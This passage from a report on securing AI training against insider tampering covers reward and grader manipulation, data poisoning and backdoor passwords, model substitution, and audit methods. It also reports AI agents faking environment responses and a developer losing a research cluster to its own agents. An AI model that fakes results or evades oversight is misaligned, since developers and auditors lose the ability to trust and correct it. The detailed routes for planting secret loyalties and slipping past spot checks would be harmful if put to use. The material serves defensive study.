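The table groups all 43 controls and assesses what each group does against a thief and against a tamperer. The standard doesn't classify them this way.

| Group of controls | Number | Against theft of weights | Against tampering with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | 1 | Strong | Strong, if it covers data and graders |
| Vetting, monitoring and agreements for staff | 4 | Strong | Useful, though a bad edit can resemble normal work |
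| Guarded entry to buildings | 2 | Strong against intruders | Useful against intruders, weak against staff |
| Screening of incoming data | 5 | Slight | Direct, but detectors are unreliable |
| Permitted and signed code only | 2 | Strong | Strong for programs, weak for labels and rubrics |
| Hardened AI chips | 5 | Strong | Protects the calculation, not the inputs |
| Separate networks | 3 | Strong | Useful against outsiders |
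| Cap on outgoing data | 1 | Very strong | None |
| Encrypted links and protected cables | 4 | Strong | Detects changes in transit |
| Shielding and a ban on wireless devices | 2 | Useful | Slight |
| Checks on hardware and suppliers | 14 | Useful | Useful against sabotaged equipment |

The two-person approval rule is probably the easiest to extend. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which actions need two people, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models or their cryptographic keys. A developer could add changes to graders and training data to its list without redesigning the control, but the problems with busy or compromised reviewers described earlier would apply to these changes too.

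Staff controls also serve both purposes, but each requires monitoring for different behaviour. A thief may make unusual copies or move a lot of data, while a tamperer may change one line of a file she edits every week. A program that searches for unusual downloads would miss her. The standard's staff controls have five sensitivity levels, with the strictest vetting for people with direct custody of weights. A researcher who writes rubrics may never touch the weights, so a developer that assigned levels by access to weights alone would vet her too lightly.

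Hardened chips protect the calculation that turns scores into new weights. Under the standard, a chip must be able to block its host computer from accessing its memory, accept only signed firmware, and prove to other machines what it is running. This would stop an intruder who controlled the host from altering weights in the chip's memory. But if a hardened chip is given a false score, it will still correctly compute the update from that score.

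Attackers can sabotage a model by corrupting memory. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, cite research in which attackers substantially reduced a model's accuracy by using a method like Rowhammer on graphics processors. Rowhammer involves reading memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Such sabotage is much easier than giving a model a chosen loyalty. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. An investigator who finds an unexplained difference in a training run therefore has to consider faulty hardware as well as tampering.

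Encrypting stored weights prevents a thief who copies the file from reading it, but does little to stop someone from changing the data that the training program will read next. Encrypted links can include a check that reveals changes made in transit, and the standard requires such links between AI chips and between facilities. The check would reveal changes to a reward score on the way, but not a score that was already false when it was sent.

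### Two terabytes out, one megabyte in

The cap on outgoing data is one of the strongest defences against theft and the least relevant to tampering. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier storage example takes up 2 TB. In the experiment on pretraining data described earlier, 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each were enough for a simple backdoor. At roughly four bytes per token, they take up

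250 × 1,150 × 4 = 1.15 million bytes,

or about 1.15 MB. The thief has to move about 1.7 million times as much data as the poisoner.

If a developer sets the cap so that copying out the model would take a year, about 63 KB can leave per second. Even if the same cap applied to incoming data, the 250 documents would pass through in 18 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues propose the cap only for outgoing data, and they note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

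A strict cap on incoming data would not be practical for pretraining. The 100-trillion-token corpus in Banerjee and Aarne's example is about 400 TB of text, 200 times the size of the model. The developer has to let all of that in, and the poison would make up about three parts in a billion of it.

Tampering with rewards can involve even less data. Deleting the minus sign from a rubric makes the file one character shorter, and replacing a score of 0 with a 1 doesn't change the size of the record. Limits on data volume can't detect such changes, so the developer has to control who can make edits and what those edits contain.

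### Why write access is harder to restrict

Few people have a good reason to read all of a model's weights. RAND recommends interfaces that let researchers use the weights but not copy them. Some of its experts wanted the number of people with direct access reduced to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Almost nobody needs to edit the weights by hand, since the training program updates them. A developer can therefore let only that program write to the weight files. But the program's inputs determine how it updates the weights, and researchers change those inputs every day when they add tasks, correct reference answers, adjust penalties and replace graders. Anyone who can do this without review has indirect write access to the weights.

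An interface could let a researcher submit a dataset and a grader, train the model with them, and return only test results. This would protect the weights very well against theft, because the researcher would never see them. But she could still use the interface to train a backdoor into the model.

The number of people makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest or having a compromised account. If 20 people can read the weights, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2%. If 400 people can change data or graders, it is

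1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

These figures are invented. AI coding agents would increase the second number further. The developer can't cut the 400 to 20 without stopping most research, so it has to rely on the approval rules described earlier.

### Where secrecy gets in the way

To prevent theft, a developer wants as few people as possible to see sensitive material, which can make tampering harder to discover. Suppose each person who reads a grader has an independent 2% chance of noticing a hidden bonus. The chance that at least one notices is about 87% with 100 readers and 18% with ten. OpenAI's employees recognised the goblin habit in GPT-5.5 as soon as they tried the model. A developer that let only a few people test its models might take longer to notice such a habit.

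Strict secrecy may also discourage reports of tampering. The SL5 Standard requires people with the most sensitive jobs to accept special restrictions even after they leave. An employee who suspects an executive of tampering might not know whom she is allowed to tell. The developer could reduce this problem by naming someone outside the executive's control who is allowed to hear such reports.

To save bandwidth under the cap on outgoing data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave could remove a model's "thinking tokens", its written reasoning, from answers before they leave. But OpenAI now requires monitoring of that reasoning when its most capable models use tools in training. A developer that did both would have to run the monitor inside the enclave, which would conflict with the standard's call for as little software there as possible.

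Investigators would have a similar problem with training records. At 63 KB per second, the 0.8 TB rollout log from the earlier storage example would take almost five months to leave the enclave, and the 33 TB log would take more than 16 years. The standard permits larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and investigators could also work inside the enclave. Digests of the weights at each of 10,000 steps would take about five seconds in total to send.

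Secrecy can also help defenders. Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of how audits and data filters work, because an attacker who can test poisoned data against the real filter may find a version that passes. So it makes sense to keep the test questions and filter settings secret while letting many employees read the graders. Access to the weights can remain very limited.

### Replacing the finished model

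An attacker can also replace the finished model without tampering with its training run. She copies the approved checkpoint within the developer's network, trains the copy to serve her, and makes the deployment software load it under the original's name. The auditors tested the original, so nobody has tested the model people use. The cap on outgoing data doesn't stop this attack because the new model doesn't have to leave the network.

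An attacker may not need to replace the whole weight file. Many systems can load an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. The main file's digest would still match the approved one, so the deployment software also has to check every adapter. It has to check the system prompt too, since a prompt can direct a model to serve someone's interests without changing its weights. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was a crude example.

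A replacement could be limited to a few users, or to the copies that work on the developer's own research, so audits of the public version would not detect it. The second case is especially dangerous if those copies help to train later models.

Weight security is much more useful here than against poisoned data, because this attacker needs access to the weights, hardware to train a copy on, and permission to deploy it. RAND's SL2 measures include monitoring copies of the weights across the network, which could expose the attacker's copy. SL3 also requires several people to approve sensitive operations. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval before a model goes into production, although their main concern is someone deploying the wrong model by accident. Approval works only if the software loads exactly the files that were approved.

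### Davidson's three scenarios

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson used substitution to distinguish three states of security a developer might be in. He called the note rough and was less confident than usual in its conclusions.

| What the developer does | An attacker's likely route | What research on AI models can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Deploy a different model that nobody audited | Demonstrations of the danger |
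| Also prevents anyone from replacing the model or its prompt | Add poisoned data that leaves no record | Better audits and ways to remove or override backdoors |
| Also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Use data that looks harmless, or that she has tested against the filter | Better filters, and audits that use the record |

Davidson suspected that the leading companies audited only their trained models. If so, replacing a deployed model may be easier than any sophisticated poisoning attack, and better audits would not help, because the altered model never goes through one.

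In the second scenario, defenders still don't know what went into the model. They might train in ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour, train them out again, and hope this also removes the attacker's unknown password. Another idea is a master password that overrides all the others, which the developer would include whenever it runs the model. Davidson proposes these as experiments, and they may not work on a hidden trigger. He expects that this level of protection will eventually not be enough.

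A complete record of the training data gives defenders a strong advantage, but he describes ways around it. An attacker with access to a half-trained model could make a secretly loyal copy, measure how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking examples that would push the original's weights in the same direction. The developer could respond by checking where any data created during training came from before using it.

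Davidson also worries about a password that removes all of a model's safety limits and makes it follow any instruction. He considers this much less dangerous than a secret loyalty but possibly much harder to prevent. An insider could use such a model to plant a secret loyalty in its successors, or use the password on the models meant to report her.

He thinks companies will more likely than not track all their training data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because capable AI will speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects them to have only audits and protection against substitution. He would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into the case where companies have both of those protections, 40% into the case where they track all their data, and 5% into the case where they have only audits.

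He gave no evidence for his guess about current practice, and companies' security may have improved since January. But OpenAI's July incident makes the guess more plausible, because a developer that can lose control of a research cluster to its own agents can't assume it is protected against substitution.

For reinforcement learning, even the best of the three scenarios is incomplete, because a record of training data could contain every task and answer but omit how the graders scored them. The developer should also keep the grader records described earlier.

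### What developers and NIST say about training integrity

Developers' safety frameworks usually require stronger security as models become more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that these frameworks often define security levels by the attackers a model should withstand, which makes it easy to adopt a scale designed to assess protection against theft.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security aligned with particular RAND levels once a model reaches certain capabilities, and presents this security as protection against the exfiltration of weights. The recommendations therefore share the limits of RAND's levels. A model could meet the recommended level even if the people who write its graders worked under much weaker controls.

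The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for models with "High" capability. The controls it describes include access management, secure software development and audits, which would help against tampering as well as theft. It doesn't set a separate standard for reward integrity. The monitoring and isolation OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident are more directly relevant because they apply to training.

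Of the three, Anthropic names the problem most fully, since the policy and roadmap described earlier mention both unauthorised changes to models and manipulated training. But the policy only recommends its strongest insider protections to the industry, and the central logs are still planned.

NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its guidance on secure software development, is more specific about what to protect. It advises developers to guard training data and weights against unauthorised modification, check data for signs of poisoning, and track the data's provenance where they know it. It also lists reward models among the components to keep in secure storage. The practices are voluntary and don't specify how many people should approve a change to a reward. NIST plans to draw on this guidance in new AI additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the SL5 Standard is also based.

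The draft SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, open for comment until 25 September 2026, lists data poisoning and insider sabotage among the threats to data centres, and counts AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously. It also calls for chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its eventual influence on a model's weights. This is ambitious, because it is much easier to record which examples a training step used than what each example taught the model. The draft offers possible solutions in general terms and doesn't discuss graders or rewards, so a data centre could follow its advice on data and still keep no record of which grader produced which score.

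## Verifying that the controls worked

A developer that says it protected its reward signal is claiming that the controls exist, that they were in force throughout a particular training run, and that the reward itself was sound. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. In May 2025, xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but someone bypassed it. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal went through the company's normal process in 2025 and still helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

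To check that a control exists, an auditor can read the rules and then try to break them. For example, she could submit a harmless but unapproved grader to the training cluster and see whether the cluster rejects it. This shows only whether the check was working that day. If an administrator had switched it off for a week in March, a test in June would not reveal that. The auditor may not be able to tell from the finished model either, because poisoned data may leave no obvious trace there, as Banerjee and Aarne note. To learn whether a control was in force throughout the training run, she needs evidence from the run.

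That evidence can't show that the reward was sound, because if two reviewers approved a rubric with a hidden bonus, every score will still match the approved rubric. But once the auditor knows which grader produced every score, she can test that grader with the matched pairs and independent graders described earlier, knowing that it is the one that trained the model.

### Dividing a run into parts

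A developer can finalize pretraining data before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during the run, and each batch of rollouts depends on the weights from the previous step. An auditor must verify that the recorded checkpoint generated the rollouts, that the registered grader gave the recorded scores, that the weight update followed from those scores, and that nothing else changed the weights.

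| What the auditor checks | Method | Can she repeat it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint wrote these rollouts | Run the recorded text through the checkpoint and compare probabilities | Only with special software; otherwise within a tolerance |
| A program gave these scores | Run it again in the same sandbox image | Usually, except for time limits and calls to outside services |
| A reward model gave these scores | Score the stored text again | With special software; otherwise within a small tolerance |
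| A language model with a rubric gave these scores | Grade the stored text again | With special software, if she has the weights; otherwise only on average |
| The advantages follow from the scores | Recalculate them | Yes, apart from negligible rounding |
| The update follows from the advantages | Train again from the last checkpoint | With special software; otherwise within a tolerance |
| Nothing else changed the weights | Compare the digest after each step with the digest before the next, then replay a sample | Yes for the digests; the replay has the same limits as the update |

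An auditor can check every score and advantage, and a sample of the weight updates. In the hypothetical run described earlier, with 41 million rollouts, recalculating every advantage takes a few arithmetic operations per rollout. Grading all the rollouts again with the cheap Gemma model would cost about $18,500 at the prices Plesner and colleagues estimated for medical tasks. Repeating all the weight updates, however, would mean doing most of the training again.

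### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order of a sum can change its result. In a common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. This means that

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the lanes in different orders, which can change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons that results differ between chips. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different kinds of chip.

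When a language model generates text and two candidate words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can determine which one it writes, and everything after that word may differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the weights, prompt and software are the same and the model always picks the most likely word. The paper traces the differences to the type and number of processors and to the batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together.

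Engineers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one set of programs produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. They then worked with another project, slime, to make reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible. This result is the most relevant to protecting rewards because most work on repeatable training covers only pretraining or fine-tuning.

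*IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes a system for auditing language-model services, calls exact reproduction infeasible. That seems too strong for a developer that controls its own hardware and software, though it is more reasonable for a commercial service that processes many customers' requests together and can't give up a third of its speed.

### Checking the rollouts without generating them again

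To check whether the checkpoint generated a rollout, an auditor can give it the recorded text and calculate the probability it assigns to each word. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the checkpoint can process all the recorded words at once. If a different model generated the rollout, the checkpoint will probably assign low probabilities to many of the words.

This shows only that the text was plausible, because a tamperer could have generated a thousand attempts with the right checkpoint and logged only the 64 that suited her. The developer can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that calculates each number from the seed and a position, so an auditor can recalculate any of them later.

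Suppose the checkpoint gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the software writes "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number was 0.73, the rollout should contain "no". The boundary might be 0.6001 on another chip, but the answer would still be "no", so a log that contains "yes" is wrong. The answer is uncertain only when the number is very close to the boundary. *IMMACULATE* similarly has the service commit to the numbers behind each choice of word, which makes the choices exactly repeatable, and it allows a tolerance only for the calculations that produced those numbers.

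Rollouts by agents are harder to verify because they include responses from an environment. A website may have changed since training, so the auditor has to accept the recorded response as an input. She can confirm that the checkpoint would have acted as recorded, given that response, but not that the response was real. To confirm that, she needs a record made outside the agent's machine, because agents can fake responses, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

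Grades can also be hard to reproduce. A program that passed under a three-second limit may fail on the auditor's slower machine. If another company hosted the grading model and has since withdrawn it, nobody can repeat those scores. A developer that wants a verifiable run should therefore use graders whose weights it can store.

### Replay within a tolerance

In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning, a way to prove who trained a model by repeating selected parts of its training. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) so that governments could check whether large training runs, including each other's, followed rules. A developer would keep a transcript of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the recorded data, and check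 whether the result was close to the later one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this into a set of tests. They measured the mismatch between the recorded checkpoint W and the recalculated one Ŵ relative to how far training had moved the weights from the previous checkpoint W₀:

mismatch = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ )

If both versions moved 10 units from W₀ and ended 0.2 apart, the mismatch is 2%. When honest repeats can differ by 2%, the auditor has to accept mismatches up to 2%, so a tamperer can pass the check by keeping the change small enough.

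Choi and colleagues also found a less compute-intensive test for each segment of a training run. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well, so an auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data the developer declared. When applied to 1% of the data, their new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They reveal missing data but not secret additions, because the auditor doesn't know which undeclared text to test.

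To detect added data, a verifier has to replay the training segment. In an experiment with the small model GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data, taken from code, to a single segment, and replaying it revealed the addition. But they warn that their methods don't catch small additions of data or small changes to the weights, either of which could create a backdoor.

Their protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. It derives the order of the training data from a digest of the whole dataset to stop a developer from inventing a false transcript afterwards, but in reinforcement learning the dataset doesn't exist when training begins. Shavit mentions the same difficulty. A developer could instead commit in advance to the starting weights, tasks, graders, settings and random seeds. With fully reproducible software, those would determine every rollout that didn't depend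 on an outside environment.

### Exact replay

Two recent projects remove the tolerance, with very different overhead. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The company records a digest for every step and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. When training ends, it commits to the whole record by giving the auditor a final digest. The random sample of steps to check is drawn only after that, so the company can't limit its tampering to steps that won't be checked.

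For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and trains forward from it. Besides the weights, she needs the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data, since any of these can change the result. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps across models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched the original bit for bit. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

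In one test, researchers planted three faults in a 100-step training run and had an auditor start checking ten random steps. The first seven passed, but the eighth exposed a false report that the weights hadn't moved, and the audit stopped there. It had taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The audit never reached a skipped update later in the run, but separate targeted checks caught that and the third fault, a false report of the loss.

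Most of the overhead falls on the developer before any audit begins. Deterministic software and record-keeping made training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model between 13% and 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the deterministic calculations, while digests and commitments added less than 1%.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They wanted anyone to be able to check it with ordinary equipment, so they fixed the order of every sum, within each chip and between machines. A graphics card, an ordinary processor and an Apple computer therefore all give the same bits. Because no single person could repeat the whole run at home, they published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a digest for every step, and they hope many volunteers will each verify a few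 steps.

On the researchers' six-machine cluster, this software ran about five times slower than a standard optimised version. Computing a digest of the complete training state at every step cut throughput by a further 22%, though they expect to remove most of that loss by computing digests on the graphics processors.

If the digests match exactly, an auditor knows that the record of the replayed step is accurate and that no undeclared example affected the result. But neither project's method can establish that the declared data was harmless. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the company recorded correctly, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove a model's biases.

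Neither project tested reinforcement learning. A developer could probably combine their methods with the reproducible software from SGLang and slime, but agents that wait on networks, crash or share machines would make a run much harder to repeat exactly.

### The odds of a spot check

An auditor who replays only part of a run may miss the tampering. If she replays each segment with probability s, and tampering touches k segments, her chance of replaying at least one of them is

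1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If an auditor replays a random 5% of a training run's segments and 10 segments were tampered with, the chance of catching the tampering is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If 60 segments were tampered with, the chance rises to about 95%. If only one was, the chance is 5%, and the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run to be 95% sure of catching it.

An attacker may need to tamper with only one segment. She could replace all the weights in it or alter many scores. The experiments described earlier created backdoors with between 32 and 250 poisoned items, and a single step of the hypothetical run has 4,096 rollouts. Those experiments didn't test one step of reinforcement learning, which might well be too little, but a segment would contain 100 steps if the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Making all her changes in one segment would keep her risk of being caught at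 5%, compared with 40% if she spread them over ten.

The auditor can improve the odds of catching tampering by choosing some segments deliberately. She could make it a rule to replay the last segment before release, any segment with an emergency override, and any in which the weights moved unusually far. Xia and colleagues tested a version of this by drawing most of the sample from the 15% of steps with the most unusual training statistics. That group contained 60% of the steps where they had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, but at most 20% of those where they had skipped an update. This method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases, but lengthened it by 38% in a case where the tampering did not show up in the statistics.

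A false score would probably also give no warning, because the update it causes looks normal, and that is a good reason to check scores separately. If scores are exactly repeatable, the auditor can grade every stored rollout again and find the one step where somebody changed them without relying on chance. The spot check then only has to find changes to the weights or the update code.

At the overhead Xia and colleagues measured, making a $100 million run repeatable would add $13 million to $50 million to its cost. Replaying 5% of the run would add another $6 million to $8 million. If repeatability made the run five times slower, as it did for OPEN-1B, it would add $400 million. These estimates are rough because a large reinforcement-learning run spends its time differently from these experiments, but they suggest that reducing the overhead of deterministic software would lower audit costs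 more than replaying smaller samples would.

It also matters who owns the machines that run the replay. A dishonest developer could falsify the result if the auditor used its cluster, but using the auditor's own cluster would require the developer to hand over its weights and data. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer would first give the auditor only digests of the transcript, then later load the real files into the shared cluster, where software would check them against the digests. Confidentiality is much less of a problem for an internal security team looking for a dishonest employee.

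### Chips that attest to what they run

Chip-based attestation could cover every step without rerunning any of them. Atlas, described earlier, relies on it and added less than 8% to training time in small tests. The chip signs a digest of the software it has loaded, so an auditor who trusts the manufacturer can confirm that the approved training program or grader was running. To cover rewards, the signed statement must also include digests of the grader's settings, inputs and scores, because the software digest doesn't show what the grader read.

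*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out evaluations inside protected areas of NVIDIA H100 chips, using software from OpenMined. So far these trials have involved only small systems that are not in production.

The main weakness is physical access, because a developer keeps its chips in its own building. Shavit reports that hardware specialists generally believe someone with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation. He therefore recommends inspecting a random sample of chips, because most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. The chips would also save digests of their weights at random moments, since a developer that knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just beforehand.

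Chip inspections are much better at catching large training runs than small ones. Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days, if each chip saved its weights about once every ten days. For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, the verifier would need 60 samples a year to catch a run about 400 times the size of GPT-3's, but about 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3's. Fine-tuning a stolen checkpoint might take far less computing power than that, so inspections would be unlikely to catch a tamperer who did it.

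### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the chips either. To make the proof, the developer expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

Producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation itself. In 2023 Choi and colleagues dismissed cryptographic methods of this kind as too slow to be practical for training. Xia and colleagues describe two newer systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that produce proofs for LoRA fine-tuning. Their own checker, which doesn't hide any data, required 424,014 equations for a single training step of a toy model with two layers and a width of 64. Frontier models have billions or trillions of parameters, and a complete proof for reinforcement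 learning would have to cover the rollouts and the grader as well as the update.

An earlier system, VeriML, reduces the computation needed by proving only randomly chosen steps, but the auditor has the same chance of missing tampering as in any other spot check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

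A valid proof can also omit something important. When Xia and colleagues removed the identifier for the training specification from their checker, it accepted a run with a different base model. When they removed the link to the data, it accepted unregistered batches. If a proof for reinforcement learning didn't specify the grader's version, the developer could change graders mid-run and the proof would still be valid.

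### Anthropic's inference verification

The closest work to these methods at a leading developer is aimed at checking a finished model, not its training. In 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype that could sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic was worried that very sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve them.

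On 19 October Anthropic reported that the prototype runs on production inference, the system that answers real requests. The company renamed the method from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks it can gain enough confidence in several ways and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The same project led to the signing of internal token traffic described earlier, which caught one harmless fault.

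A signature shows that a message hasn't changed since a system signed it, while the prototype is meant to show which weights produced the message. Using the prototype in training could help Anthropic confirm that the recorded checkpoint generated the rollouts, but Anthropic would still have to verify the scores and updates by other means.

One fault is some evidence that the signatures work on real traffic, but little evidence of how they would perform against an insider with a signing key. Anthropic also gives no figures for the prototype's cost or error rate, so outsiders cannot verify its success.

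### What outside auditors would see

All these methods need someone to choose the samples, read the results and report them honestly. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts do this with access to confidential information, much as accountants audit a company's finances. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give. The table shows what each level offers for training. The column on reward tampering is an inference from the access auditors would have.

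| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access to training | Reward tampering it might expose | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements | Almost none | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the data, staff interviews | Careless records or missing approvals in the samples | Early to mid-2026 |
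| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Most concealment, if auditors examine the graders | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by the developer | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

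Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expect audits at these levels to find mistakes and carelessness, but not fraud. If a junior researcher tampers with rewards, the company is a victim and will probably help the auditor, so samples of the logs could be useful even at AAL-2. If the chief executive is responsible, the company may choose what the auditor sees, so the auditor would need at least AAL-3.

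The descriptions of the levels mention training logs, training data and proof of training, but not rewards or graders. At AAL-3 auditors may examine any system, so they could inspect graders if they thought to request them. At AAL-2 an auditor could receive every record she requested and reproduce the company's safety tests without ever seeing a reward component. A developer and its auditor could prevent this omission by listing grader versions, component scores and approvals among the records to sample.

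Current practice mostly falls well short of this. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators can often only query a model, receive limited information that they frequently can't verify, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These evaluators were looking for dangerous capabilities, and that kind of access doesn't let them check any step of training.

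Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. An embedded evaluator could keep her own copy of each day's log digest, choose at random which segments to replay, and ask about a grader change while people still remember it. She should not approve grader changes, because she would later have to audit her own decisions. The commitment is to deeper access in general and may not cover graders.

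Law and politics are moving in the same direction. Illinois SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and several leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Whether auditors examine the graders under either one will depend on what they have to check. If their task is to confirm that a developer follows its own safety framework, they will have little reason to look at rewards, because the frameworks described earlier contain hardly any specific commitments about them. Developers could change that before 2028 by promising in their frameworks not to train any released model with an unapproved grader, which would give auditors a definite claim to test.
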